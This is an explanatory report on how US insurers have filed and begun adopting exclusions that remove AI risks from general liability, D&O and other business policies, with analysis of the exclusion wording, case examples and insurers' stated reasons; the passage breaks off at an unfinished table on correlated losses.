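# Insurers' moves to exclude AI risks from corporate policies

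## How business policies cover AI, and what insurers have done to exclude it

Since 2025, insurers in the United States have been preparing to exclude artificial intelligence from ordinary business insurance. An exclusion is a term that removes a class of losses the policy would otherwise cover. AIG, W. R. Berkley, Great American, Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway have asked state regulators to let them use AI exclusions. The organisation that drafts the industry's standard wording has also published exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code), which any insurer that uses its forms can adopt. It is much harder to establish how many businesses have lost cover as a result.

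### Policies, endorsements and filings

A US business usually buys several policies, each for a different kind of loss. The commercial general liability (CGL) policy pays when outsiders hold the business responsible for harm. Coverage A is for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B is for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O), covers bad advice and faulty services. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance protects the people who run a company, for example when shareholders sue them. Cyber insurance covers data breaches and attacks on computer systems. An umbrella or excess policy pays once a large claim has used up the limit of the policy beneath it.

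Most of this wording predates generative AI and neither mentions nor excludes AI, but many AI losses still fall within it. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, a guide for corporate buyers in Britain, describes many AI incidents as familiar claims such as fraud, negligent advice, defamation or bodily injury. The law firm Jones Day (2026) says a securities suit over a company's exaggerated statements about AI may fall under D&O or cyber insurance, and a privacy claim over biometric technology may fall under cyber, technology E&O or CGL.

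Lawyers use the term "silent cover" when an ordinary policy covers AI losses because none of its terms exclude them (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Affirmative cover names the risk and promises to pay for it. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, people in the market generally agree that today's policies cover AI. The trade journalist Mark Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports a warning that silent wording could leave claims in dispute. Both can be true, because a policy without an AI exclusion should pay for an ordinary insured loss caused by AI, but the policyholder may have to argue for the money.

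Insurers change a policy's terms by adding a page called an endorsement, which can widen or narrow cover. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* describes an endorsement from the insurer QBE that pays fines under the EU's AI Act up to 2.5% of the policy's limit. A cap like this, on one type of loss within a larger limit, is called a sublimit. Many US insurers take their policies and endorsements from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a PHL Firm estimate that roughly 82% of US property and casualty policies are based on ISO forms.

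States, not the federal government, regulate this wording. An insurer that wants to use a new form generally files it with the regulator in each state where it sells the policy. The regulator may then approve the form, and under some states' "file-and-use" laws the insurer can treat it as approved if the regulator does not reject it within a set time. From its effective date, the form is in force in that state and the insurer may attach it to policies there. A customer loses cover only when the insurer attaches the form to their policy, usually at the annual renewal, so an exclusion can be in force in many states without being part of any customer's policy.

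### The record since July 2025

ISO published its generative-AI forms in July 2025. Rosanes (2026) counts six forms and describes three in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. The broadest of the three, CG 40 47, applies to both Coverage A and Coverage B of the CGL policy. CG 40 48 applies only to Coverage B. CG 35 08 is for products and completed operations, meaning harm that a product or finished job causes later.

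ISO filed the AI forms as part of a larger multistate package with a proposed effective date of 1 January 2026. The package also introduced endorsements on assault or battery, human trafficking and punitive damages, and updated ISO's war exclusion (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). Insurers began filing the AI forms about a month after publication, before the general press noticed.

On 23 November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims from it would probably become more common. Berkley's proposal was the broadest, excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to the Financial Times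 report as quoted in Wilkins's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*. Berkley had also introduced an absolute exclusion that year for its D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability policies, drafted to remove coverage for every claim with any link to AI.

AIG filed AI exclusions, but a spokesperson told the Financial Times that the company had "no plans to implement them at this time". Tom's Hardware adds that AIG wanted the option available in case claims grew in number and size. Filing the exclusions did not in itself change any customer's cover.

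ISO's forms became available on 1 January 2026. They are optional, even for an insurer that takes the rest of its CGL policy from ISO. Filing still sped up, and monthly supporting filings peaked at 413 in February, according to a count that Rosanes reports.

The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage* (23 April 2026) reported, according to PYMNTS, that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers had asked to exclude AI-related damages from general liability policies. State regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland, and some exclusions had begun to take effect in January. Approval allows the insurers to drop cover but does not show whether they did so, or for whom. CSIS interprets the approvals as large insurers securing the option to exclude AI ahead of the next renewals, and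 counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported in October 2026 that some UK insurers were replacing silent cover with affirmative wording across their major commercial lines, while US insurers kept to exclusions. CFC, a London specialist, had written explicit AI cover into seven product lines that June, according to CSIS.

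### Filed, approved and in force

Insuraviews, a company that turns insurers' filings into searchable data, put the approval rate for generative-AI exclusions at just over 41%, far below the 80% figure, and the disapproval rate at under 1%. It studied more than 40,000 forms of all kinds that insurers filed between 1 January and 21 April 2026. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), from the Big “I”, the association of independent insurance agents, summarises the findings.

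The remaining 58% or so of the filings had neither outcome. None of the reports explains why the two approval rates differ, but timing probably accounts for much of the gap. The filings in the Insuraviews sample were at most four months old, and a form filed in early April could easily still have been awaiting a decision on the 21st. Regulators had more time to decide on the requests behind The Information's figure. Berkshire and Travelers began filing in the autumn of 2025, according to a Korean newsletter, valley.town's *인포스 위클리* (2026), which also cites Wolfe Research's analysis of thousands of filings in support of the 80% figure. The newsletter is weak evidence, though an autumn start fits the date on which ISO published its forms. The samples also differ, since The Information looked at subsidiaries of large insurers and Insuraviews looked at the market in general.

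The figures mostly agree if undecided filings are excluded. Regulators approved 41 filings for every one they disapproved, a rate of about 98%, which is higher than The Information's. By either figure, regulators have seldom rejected these forms.

When they have said no, Insuraviews found four reasons:

- The exclusion was too broad.
- The form did not define generative AI, or defined it inadequately.
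- The form removed the insurer's duty to defend, which is its obligation to pay for the policyholder's lawyers when someone sues. Regulators often regard this as overreach.
- The exclusion conflicted with new state laws on AI.

Most of these complaints are about drafting, which an insurer can fix and refile. The duty to defend is a more substantial issue, because a business can run up heavy legal costs even in a suit it wins.

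A regulator's approval of an AI exclusion is weak evidence that it thinks businesses should go without AI cover. File-and-use laws let a form through when a regulator does nothing, and CSIS points out that state regulators oversee solvency and consumer protection and do not generally direct which risks insurers take on. Regulators may still see the exclusions as a standard tool for managing risk, as an Insuraviews presenter inferred from the low disapproval rate. The presenter said that new wording usually meets more resistance.

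The third count comes from Trades Coverage, a licensed insurance seller and marketplace. Rosanes reports that the company found 4,078 state-level records of generative-AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to 31 July 2026, and that 2,369 of them (58%) were already in force. Nearly all of the 4,078 records (3,955) were in lines that contractors and small businesses commonly carry, such as CGL, umbrella, package policies and E&O.

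One insurer that files one form in every state would presumably generate about fifty state-level records. A total of 4,078 would therefore be expected from several dozen insurers filing nationally, and it doesn't imply that thousands of insurers have acted. The count is also incomplete because surplus-lines insurers, which take on risks that the ordinary market turns down, mostly do not have to file their wording.

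The 2,369 records are permissions to use a form in a state. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), published three weeks after the first article, bases its headline on the same figure. The records include umbrella, package and E&O forms as well as CGL ones, and some may be for insurers' own wording rather than ISO's. The number of policies with an exclusion could be much smaller or much larger than 2,369, because a single record allows an insurer to put the exclusion on every relevant policy it sells in that state, or on none.

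The filings do show that insurers most want the option of excluding AI in umbrella and excess policies, which pay for the largest claims. These policies accounted for about 40% of the generative-AI exclusions in the Big "I" summary. Suppose a business has a $1 million CGL policy with no AI exclusion, and above it a $10 million umbrella policy with one. If a court awards $4 million for an injury that arose from the firm's use of generative AI, the CGL insurer pays $1 million and the business must pay the other $3 million. The business could easily believe that it still has full cover, because its main policy is unchanged. The Insuraviews presenters expected insurers to add exclusions to the underlying policies too.

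Filing was also concentrated, with seven insurers accounting for over 60% of the AI exclusions, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone for almost 28%. Insuraviews took this as a sign of "coordinated form development and ISO influence rather than independent market innovation". That seems right, and it makes the totals weaker evidence about AI risk than if sixty insurers had each studied the risk and reached the same conclusion, instead of adopting a form ISO had already written.

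### Why insurers file forms they may not use

Filing an exclusion does not commit an insurer to using it, and Big "I" calls such a filing a "back-pocket tool". Insurers often file a batch of exclusions and extensions at once to secure the right to use them later. They may then apply an exclusion only to high-risk customers, or hold it back until a legal problem arises that it would help solve.

Approval takes time, and how long varies by state, so insurers have a reason to file a form before they need it. An insurer that waited for a run of bad AI claims would have to begin the approval process in each state while still renewing policies on the old terms. The Insuraviews presenters said the early filers of 2026 were preparing for the major renewal cycles.

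The ISO package probably matters here too, though this is an inference from how ISO released the forms. An insurer that keeps its CGL programme in step with ISO had a set of new endorsements to consider for January 2026, which included the AI exclusions alongside those on assault and human trafficking. For some insurers, the AI filing may have been close to a routine update.

Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped to write the forms, argued in an interview published by the trade magazine Carrier Management in July 2026 that underwriters might refuse a risk altogether if they had no exclusion available. If so, an exclusion can help a business with a worrying AI product keep a CGL policy for everything else it does. The argument is strongest where insurers apply the exclusion selectively, since it gives no reason to add one to the policy of a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter.

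### Which customers have the exclusions

Very little is known about how many insurers are adopting the forms. Lam, whose company drafted them, told Carrier Management that he did not know the number. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, said in the same article that it might not be known until renewals came in. She expected insurers to adopt some version of an AI exclusion rapidly in most lines. But she thought some might hesitate, because almost every business now uses AI and an aggressive exclusion makes a policy harder to sell. She thought some insurers might prefer to charge extra for the risk.

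The broker Gallagher has said that the exclusions have started to appear in CGL policies, according to Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. Brokers see their clients' renewals, so this is better evidence of use than filings are, but Gallagher gave no count of the policies affected. In the same article, Darryl Smith, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, said that the industry was moving from discussion to implementation and that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication of how widely insurers meant to adopt the exclusions.

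Those renewals have now mostly happened, but no public tally of them seems to exist. The main finding Rosanes reported in September was that most insurers were still silent on AI. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that in October John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh is a very large broker, and Doyle would be unlikely to speak of this as a possibility if most of its clients already had such an exclusion. In December, Lyons wrote that insurers were "starting" to address AI explicitly. These reports suggest that exclusions are at an early stage, present on some policies and absent from most, though this inference rests as much on the reports' tone as on data.

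AI exclusions would have spread slowly at first in any case, because business policies typically run for a year and most have come up for renewal only once since ISO's forms became usable. Many of those renewals came before the insurer's exclusion took effect. At the end of July, 1,709 of the Trades Coverage records were not yet in force, so a customer who renewed in March with one of those insurers could not have received the exclusion. 2027 will be the first year to begin with most of the forms available, and CSIS thinks AI exclusions could become standard for the first time in the coming round of renewals.

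Even a good count of endorsements would miss some of the change, because policyholders can lose cover without receiving a separate exclusion. The law firm Fenwick observes that insurers are also narrowing AI cover in less conspicuous places, including revised base forms, new definitions and application questions.

An individual business can check whether its own policy excludes AI. Every policy lists its forms, and ISO's broadest AI exclusion, if the policy includes it, appears there as CG 40 47 01 26 (the last four digits are the edition date, January 2026). An insurer's own exclusion will have a different number and may be much broader, so the policyholder has to read it.

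## What the exclusions say and which claims they would catch

AI exclusions differ in how they define AI, how closely a claim must relate to it, and whether it matters who used it. ISO's forms are short and limited to generative AI. W. R. Berkley's absolute exclusion has four clauses and defines AI broadly enough to include much ordinary business software.

### ISO's three forms

ISO's broadest form for the CGL policy, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury and property damage (Coverage A) and personal and advertising injury (Coverage B) "arising out of" generative AI, according to the text in PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025). CG 40 48, the subject of ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes only the Coverage B injuries. A business with CG 40 48 would lose cover for a defamatory advertisement that AI wrote but keep cover for a physical injury that AI helped to cause.

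ISO's CG 35 08 amends a separate products and completed operations policy, not the CGL policy, though press accounts present it as a narrower exclusion for a contractor's finished work. An ordinary CGL policy usually covers harm from finished work under Coverage A, so CG 40 47 alone removes that cover when the harm arises out of generative AI.

All three forms define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create "content or responses", giving text, images, audio, video and code as examples. Verisk based the definition on government sources and definitions from the NAIC, the state insurance regulators' association, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

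The definition depends on what a system can do, which may differ from what it did in a particular case. A large language model used only to sort invoices can still write text, so an insurer could argue that the exclusion applies to its sorting errors. The word "responses" is also vague. If it includes a score or a yes-or-no answer, the definition covers a lot of software that is not usually called generative.

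### Berkley's absolute exclusion

Berkley's form, PC 51380, removes cover for any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" AI in one of four ways. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* gives the full text, which comes to this:

1. Any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". The examples include AI-written content, failure to detect content that someone else made with AI, poor AI policies or training, products that incorporate AI, and a chatbot's promises.
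2. The policyholder's statements about AI, including statements about its plans and about the threats that AI poses to its business.
3. Any actual or alleged violation of a law that regulates AI or disclosures about AI.
4. Any demand or legal requirement that the company investigate, monitor or respond to the risks of AI.

The clause on statements can remove cover even from a company that uses no AI. Suppose the directors of a tutoring company tell investors that chatbots don't threaten the business, and shareholders sue when customers leave. The suit concerns the company's assessment of a threat from AI, and the clause lists such assessments. National Law Review expects insurers to use the exclusion first against "AI washing" suits, in which shareholders accuse a company of exaggerating what its AI can do. The law firm Lathrop GPM points out in *The AI Coverage Gap* that regulators and investors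 often require or encourage the disclosures that could trigger the exclusion.

The text of Berkley's form, PC 51380, amends D&O policies, fiduciary liability policies (which protect the people who run employee benefit plans) and employment practices liability policies (which pay when workers or job applicants sue an employer, for example for discrimination). Lathrop GPM names the same three lines in its account of absolute exclusions. National Law Review and much of the later coverage instead list D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability. Berkley may also want the wording in E&O policies, but the form does not show that any E&O policy has it.

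Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Most of this comes from the EU's AI Act. Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, a presentation to the Lloyd's Market Association, showed the Act's definition alongside a specimen insurance definition identical to Berkley's. The insurance definition leaves out the Act's references to autonomy and to adapting after deployment. Omitting autonomy matters more, because adapting is optional under the Act (a system "may" adapt). Without the reference to autonomy, the definition could include a spam filter, a credit score or a sales forecast. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, from the law firm Pillsbury, similarly notes that companies have used this kind of machine assistance for years.

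### Causes, allegations and users

"Arising out of" usually requires a looser connection than "caused by". Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that AI need not be the only cause of the harm. In an example from Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, an error in an AI-assisted drawing contributes to a structural failure. The insurer might refuse to pay even though the project's staff had reviewed and approved the drawing. The chain of events is longer in a white paper that Rosanes summarises, where a company uses AI to investigate workplace safety and the output contributes to a worker's injury. Haven Safety AI, which co-wrote the paper, sells software for such investigations.

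The words "actual or alleged" extend Berkley's exclusion to claims in which AI may have had no part. A company could lose its cover because a plaintiff wrongly guesses that an algorithm made a decision. ISO's AI forms do not contain the phrase, but its assault exclusion, part of the same package, applies to "actual, alleged or threatened" assault. A policyholder could therefore argue that ISO knew how to exclude mere allegations and did not do so for AI. The argument would help most when the insurer is deciding whether to pay a judgment or settlement. It would help less at the start of a suit, because the duty to defend depends mainly on what the plaintiff alleges.

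"By any person or entity" means that the AI could belong to a supplier, a competitor or a criminal. ISO's forms don't specify who used the AI, and Gallagher thinks CG 40 47 may apply to AI that a vendor or consultant used. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes a wording that is limited to generative AI used "by the insured". That wording is narrower than ISO's on who used the AI but broader on how the AI contributed, because it excludes any claim "in any way involving" that use. Policyholder Pulse quotes the same phrase from an exclusion by Hamilton Insurance Group, which lists ChatGPT and Midjourney as examples in its definition of generative AI.

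### Sublimits and partial exclusions

Some insurers cap payouts for AI losses instead of excluding them. QBE has a sublimit for "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into a company's language models and use them without paying. A cyber policy with a $5 million limit would pay about $250,000 for it, according to Life Insurance International's summary of a Financial Times report. Beazley drafted caps on AI losses from regulatory breaches, but said no active policy contained them.

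Brokers and policyholders' lawyers told the Financial Times that insurers might later apply such caps to other AI risks. QBE (2025) had announced the LLMjacking term as new cover, and it says that the main policy still covers conventional cyber incidents caused by AI. The broker Assured responded to the FT report in *FT Coverage on AI and Cyber Insurance* (2026) and agreed with QBE. It argues that most cyber policies do not expressly cover LLMjacking, so a sublimit makes payment more certain. Assured also knew of no insurer that had denied a cyber claim because AI was involved.

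The sublimit helps a customer if the policy's general wording on unauthorised access would not have covered LLMjacking, because the customer gains $250,000 of cover. If that wording would have covered it, the customer has exchanged a disputable claim to $5 million for a reliable $250,000.

Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes those that could affect many customers at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*.

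### Five test cases

The five cases below illustrate how ISO's and Berkley's wordings differ. They are not rulings, and they assume a US policy that contains the wording, whatever insurance the companies really had.

In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's rules did not allow this, and in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay him about C$812. E&O insurance would normally cover a claim like this if it exceeded the deductible. The CGL policy would not, because the customer only lost money and a false promise is not one of the offences in Coverage B, so ISO's exclusion would make no difference. Berkley's wording mentions promises "made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent", so it would probably exclude the claim if it were in the E&O policy. The main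 doubt is whether this chatbot was AI. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how it worked, and a program that retrieves scripted answers arguably infers nothing.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI-generated search summary had falsely linked it to a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The Decoder reports that insurers cite the suit as evidence of the risk, and the news aggregator AllMind puts the claim at $110 million. Coverage B normally insures against defamation claims, but both wordings would exclude this one because generative AI produced the statement.

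Google would probably need media or technology E&O insurance, since the standard CGL policy already excludes defamation by internet search companies. The AI exclusions matter more to an ordinary business whose chatbot defames a competitor. Defamation suits over AI statements can survive an early challenge. *Google Ordered to Defend Robby Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Leonard, 2026) reports that Google failed to get another case over false AI statements dismissed in July 2026.

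The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024, when an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues and then sent money to the fraudsters. Arup lost its own money, so the CGL policy and ISO's exclusion are irrelevant. Crime insurance would normally cover the loss, as would a cyber policy that covers fraudulent payments, but neither is certain to pay. Chubb advises customers to ask whether "fraudulent instruction" clauses explicitly include deepfakes, and whether an exclusion for authorised instructions could defeat the claim. Some cyber insurers have added endorsements confirming that they cover deepfake fraud, according to Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*.

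Shareholders of a company that lost money this way might sue its directors over weak controls. D&O insurance would normally cover that claim. But Berkley's exclusion includes failure to detect content that a third party made with AI, so the directors could lose their cover even if the company had never used AI itself.

The two wordings differ most in *Mobley v. Workday*, a class action in California. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software, which employers use to screen applicants, discriminated against him by race, age and disability. An employer that used the software would normally claim on its employment practices policy, and Workday, as the vendor, on its technology E&O policy. CGL policies seldom cover job discrimination, so ISO's exclusion would rarely matter. If it did, and the software only scored applicants without writing anything, the parties would have to argue over whether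 a score is a "response" and whether the underlying model could generate text. There would be little to dispute under Berkley's exclusion, because its definition includes predictions, recommendations and decisions. Berkley's form also amends employment practices policies, so the employer would probably have no cover.

In the last case, which Matt Levin of Trades Coverage described to Rosanes, a contractor uses AI for only one estimate on a job. The CGL policy would normally cover the claim if the finished work later injured someone or damaged property. Levin says that ISO's exclusion could apply if the AI work contributed to the claim, however small a part of the project it was.

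Whether the exclusion applies should depend on what the AI did. If a generative tool miscounted the beams a floor needed and the floor collapsed, the insurer has a strong case for denying the claim. If the tool only priced the job and a plumber later left a joint loose, the insurer would have to argue that the contractor would never have won the work without the estimate. A court would probably find that connection too remote. The contractor could also argue that the estimating software was not generative.

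Berkley's form would probably not affect the contractor, because D&O policies generally exclude injury and property damage already. The same wording in a CGL policy would be a greater risk to the contractor than ISO's, since it applies to predictive software and to any service "incorporating" AI. Gallagher warns that even with ISO's form, a contractor may unknowingly breach a contract that requires standard CGL cover.

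### How courts may read the exclusions

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on an AI exclusion. Alana McMullin told Claims Journal that there was no leading case yet and that she thought the first disputes might be over D&O and E&O policies. In December, Lyons still described the coverage fights as "coming".

Judges will start by applying the same rules to AI exclusions as to any other. The insurer generally has to prove that the exclusion applies. Courts read exclusions narrowly, and if the wording has two reasonable meanings, they usually choose the one that favours the policyholder. An insurer with a duty to defend generally has to defend a whole lawsuit if any claim in it might be covered, as Policyholder Pulse explains. The insurer could therefore have to pay for lawyers in a suit that combines an AI error with ordinary mismanagement, even if the AI claim is excluded.

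Nossaman's *Judge Applies Well Established Rules of Policy Interpretation* (2026) describes a court reading an exclusion narrowly in a case that did not involve AI. An estate agency used an architect's drawings to market a house, and its insurer refused to defend the copyright suit, citing an exclusion for misappropriation or improper use of "funds, account information or other property". In February 2026 a federal judge rejected that argument and found that the insurer had a duty to defend.

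Insurers can reply that these rules help a policyholder only when the wording is unclear. Courts often read "arising out of" as requiring only a causal connection, according to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026).

Court rulings on the absolute pollution exclusion, which insurers introduced in the 1980s, suggest that courts in different states will apply AI exclusions differently. In *American States v. Koloms* (1997), the Illinois Supreme Court refused to apply the pollution exclusion to carbon monoxide from a faulty furnace because it read the exclusion as limited to traditional environmental pollution. A year later, in *Deni Associates v. State Farm*, the Florida Supreme Court read the exclusion literally and applied it to ammonia that had spilled from a blueprint machine. Florida is one of the states that have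 approved the most AI exclusions.

Policyholders' lawyers also argue against the broadest wordings on the ground that an exclusion may not "swallow" the cover a policy promises. Policyholder Pulse argues that almost any claim will soon have some connection to AI, because businesses use it in marketing, customer service, hiring and forecasting. National Law Review expects that an insurer may refuse to pay a claim simply because it mentions AI.

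Courts often reject this argument when a policy still covers some realistic claims. A restaurant with CG 40 47 is still covered if a customer slips on a wet floor, so the argument would probably fail there. It is much stronger for a software company with Berkley's exclusion in its D&O policy, since most suits against its directors might concern a product that incorporates AI.

New exclusions may also help policyholders who claim under older policies. PropertyCasualty360 says that ISO's forms clarify an existing intent not to cover generative AI, but also that adding one to a policy will generally reduce coverage. If it does, the policy presumably covered the risk before. Courts sometimes accept this reasoning, according to Policyholder Pulse. This argument could be valuable because many CGL policies cover injuries that occur during the policy period, even if the lawsuit comes years later.

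Joe Lam argues that without an exclusion, underwriters might refuse a customer altogether. This supports having some exclusion available, but not the broadest one, because an underwriter worried about a company's chatbot could exclude the chatbot and still cover claims involving its spam filter.

Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* recommends that customers ask for exceptions for incidental AI use, and for clear definitions of "AI" and "use". Dubose and Van Houten say that insurers often negotiate, but that success can depend on how important the customer is to the insurer. A small contractor usually has less bargaining power than a large company.

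## Why insurers exclude AI, and how strong the reasons are

Insurers give three main reasons for excluding AI. They can't see how the systems work or how customers use them, they have few records of past losses, and they fear that one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. The fear of simultaneous claims is the strongest reason, but it supports a much narrower exclusion than ISO's or Berkley's.

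### Opacity

Dennis Bertram, head of European cyber insurance at the specialist insurer Mosaic, told the Financial Times that AI was "too much of a black box", as Wilkins reports. Mosaic insures some software that contains AI, but not the risks of large language models such as ChatGPT. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report by Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) for the insurance industry's think tank, the Geneva Association, adds that opacity makes lawsuits harder to defend. A company may have to show how it reached a decision, but nobody can trace a generative model's output to a particular cause.

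Insurers have never needed to know exactly how people or drugs work before covering the risks they pose. Nobody can predict which surgeon will make a mistake, and scientists don't fully understand how general anaesthetics work. Insurers cover both because long claims records show roughly how often things go wrong and what it costs. Frank Schmid, chief technology officer of the reinsurer Gen Re, argues in the Geneva Association report that an insurer can likewise judge an AI application by testing its performance. Munich Re already prices one AI policy on the model's error rate.

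Testing works best when the task is narrow. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine notes in the same report that a general-purpose model answers so many kinds of question that an insurer can hardly anticipate every incident. A developer can also change the model after the insurer has tested it. Mosaic's distinction between embedded software and general-purpose models therefore makes some sense, but ISO's exclusion does not distinguish between them.

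Insurers also don't know how their customers use AI, which would be a problem even if the models were perfectly predictable. The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026) summarises 144 responses, mostly from underwriters, collected in the London market in mid-2025. Many respondents found the questions hard to answer because, the association explained, insurers were "remote to insureds' use of AI" and collected little information about it when they sold a policy.

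Economists call this information asymmetry, and it can damage an insurance market in two ways. Customers may take less care once they have cover (moral hazard), and the customers with the riskiest AI may be the keenest to buy it (adverse selection). Jia and colleagues found signs of adverse selection in a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, where heavy users of generative AI and firms that had suffered severe failures showed more demand for cover.

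Adverse selection, however, is a poor reason to exclude AI from the CGL policy. Businesses buy CGL policies whether or not they are worried about AI, so the customers include both careful and careless businesses. A separate AI policy would attract mainly businesses that expect to need it, so excluding AI from the CGL policy could make adverse selection worse.

Moral hazard is a better reason, but insurers could do more about it than they have. They could ask customers which AI tools they use, what they use them for, and who checks the output. According to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan of the law firm Slaughter and May, some insurers are considering basing cover and prices on how well a company governs its AI. Written answers aren't fully reliable, since a manager may not know which tools the staff use, and an insurer can't easily check.

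The Lloyd's respondents were not especially alarmed. Among the four scenarios with enough responses to analyse, the highest impact rating was "moderate", which they gave to AI that produces bad professional advice. Across all scenarios, respondents called customers' risk management inadequate in only 18% of responses. The Lloyd's Market Association compared relying on AI to relying on junior staff, and suggested that the difference might be one of scale. This is weak evidence that AI is safe, because the respondents had said they couldn't see how customers used it, and no scenario drew more than 19 responses. But it suggests that many underwriters saw AI errors as a familiar kind of risk.

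### Loss records and lawsuits

The comparison with surgeons depends on a long record of claims, and AI has almost none. In a February 2026 passage quoted by CSIS, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote that commercial general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

People in the industry cite lawsuits in place of claims records. They most often say that US lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025, and by 137% in 2025 alone. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) takes the first figure from a report that the broker Gallagher Re produced with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo. Testudo supplied the data and sells insurance against generative-AI lawsuits, so it benefits if businesses think such lawsuits are multiplying.

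The percentages are also hard to interpret without the number of lawsuits. A 978% rise could mean an increase from 10 lawsuits to 108 or from 100 to 1,078. The starting year, 2021, was before the release of ChatGPT, when there was little generative AI to sue over.

Other counts also show AI suits rising, but their totals differ widely. Wolfe Research estimates that consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits against US businesses in 2025, up 140% in a year, according to CSIS. J.S. Held's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) counts 73 new AI suits in the first half of 2026, or 86% of the consultancy's total for all of 2025. That implies about 85 suits in 2025, less than an eighth of Wolfe's figure, so the two firms must be counting very different things.

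The growth in AI lawsuits only partly justifies excluding AI from the CGL policy, because many of the suits are of kinds the policy doesn't cover anyway. The largest categories that Carrier Management reports from Testudo's data are patent infringement (11.9%), copyright infringement (11.2%) and "personal injury", which includes privacy and similar claims (10.2%). Standard CGL policies already exclude patent suits and most copyright suits, though some of the privacy claims may fall under Coverage B. ISO's broadest form also removes cover for bodily injury and property damage, and these counts provide little evidence of a surge in either.

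CSIS argues that insurers can't estimate an average AI loss, because known losses run from C$812 (Air Canada) to $1.5 billion (Anthropic's copyright settlement). It attributes all its examples to systems that generate false content, but the Anthropic settlement was over pirated books. Different policies would cover claims over false content and claims over piracy. Losses involving electricity vary just as widely, and insurers handle this by pricing shops and power stations separately.

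The shortage of data is a real problem, but excluding AI prolongs it, because insurers that do so will receive few AI claims to learn from. Jia and colleagues advise insurers to start with small, limited policies rather than wait for perfect data. Some insurers have presumably been paying for AI errors under silent policies for years without recording that AI was involved. They could start learning from those claims by adding a question about AI to the claims form.

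A Testudo executive told Insurance Times that many insurers had called AI "an impossible market" for lack of data, but that Testudo had the data and could price a customer's risk the same day. Lawsuit filings help insurers estimate how often companies get sued, but are much less useful for estimating what an insurer will eventually pay. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no published record of how losses developed for any of the specialist AI products it studied.

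AI insurance products don't closely match known incidents. Leung and colleagues cite a companion paper that compares cover with 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products cover model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, though none of the recorded incidents involved it. Three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent type of incident. Drift may cause losses that companies don't publicise, but insurers can't base prices on losses they don't know about.

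### Correlated losses

Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the insurance industry could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not 1,000 or 10,000 losses from one AI provider's mistake. He called the second case "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

Some simple arithmetic shows why correlation matters so much. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each has a 1% chance per year of a single $1 million claim. The insurer should expect 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. That average is the same whether the claims are independent or all arrive together, but the variation around it is very different. The variance of the number of claims is

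n p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

where n is the number of policies, p is the chance of a claim on each, and r is the correlation between claims on any two policies. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year strays from the average, is the square root of the variance. Multiplying it by $1 million gives the figures below.

| Correlation (r) | Expected yearly loss | Standard deviation | One-in-200-year loss |
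|---|---|---|---|
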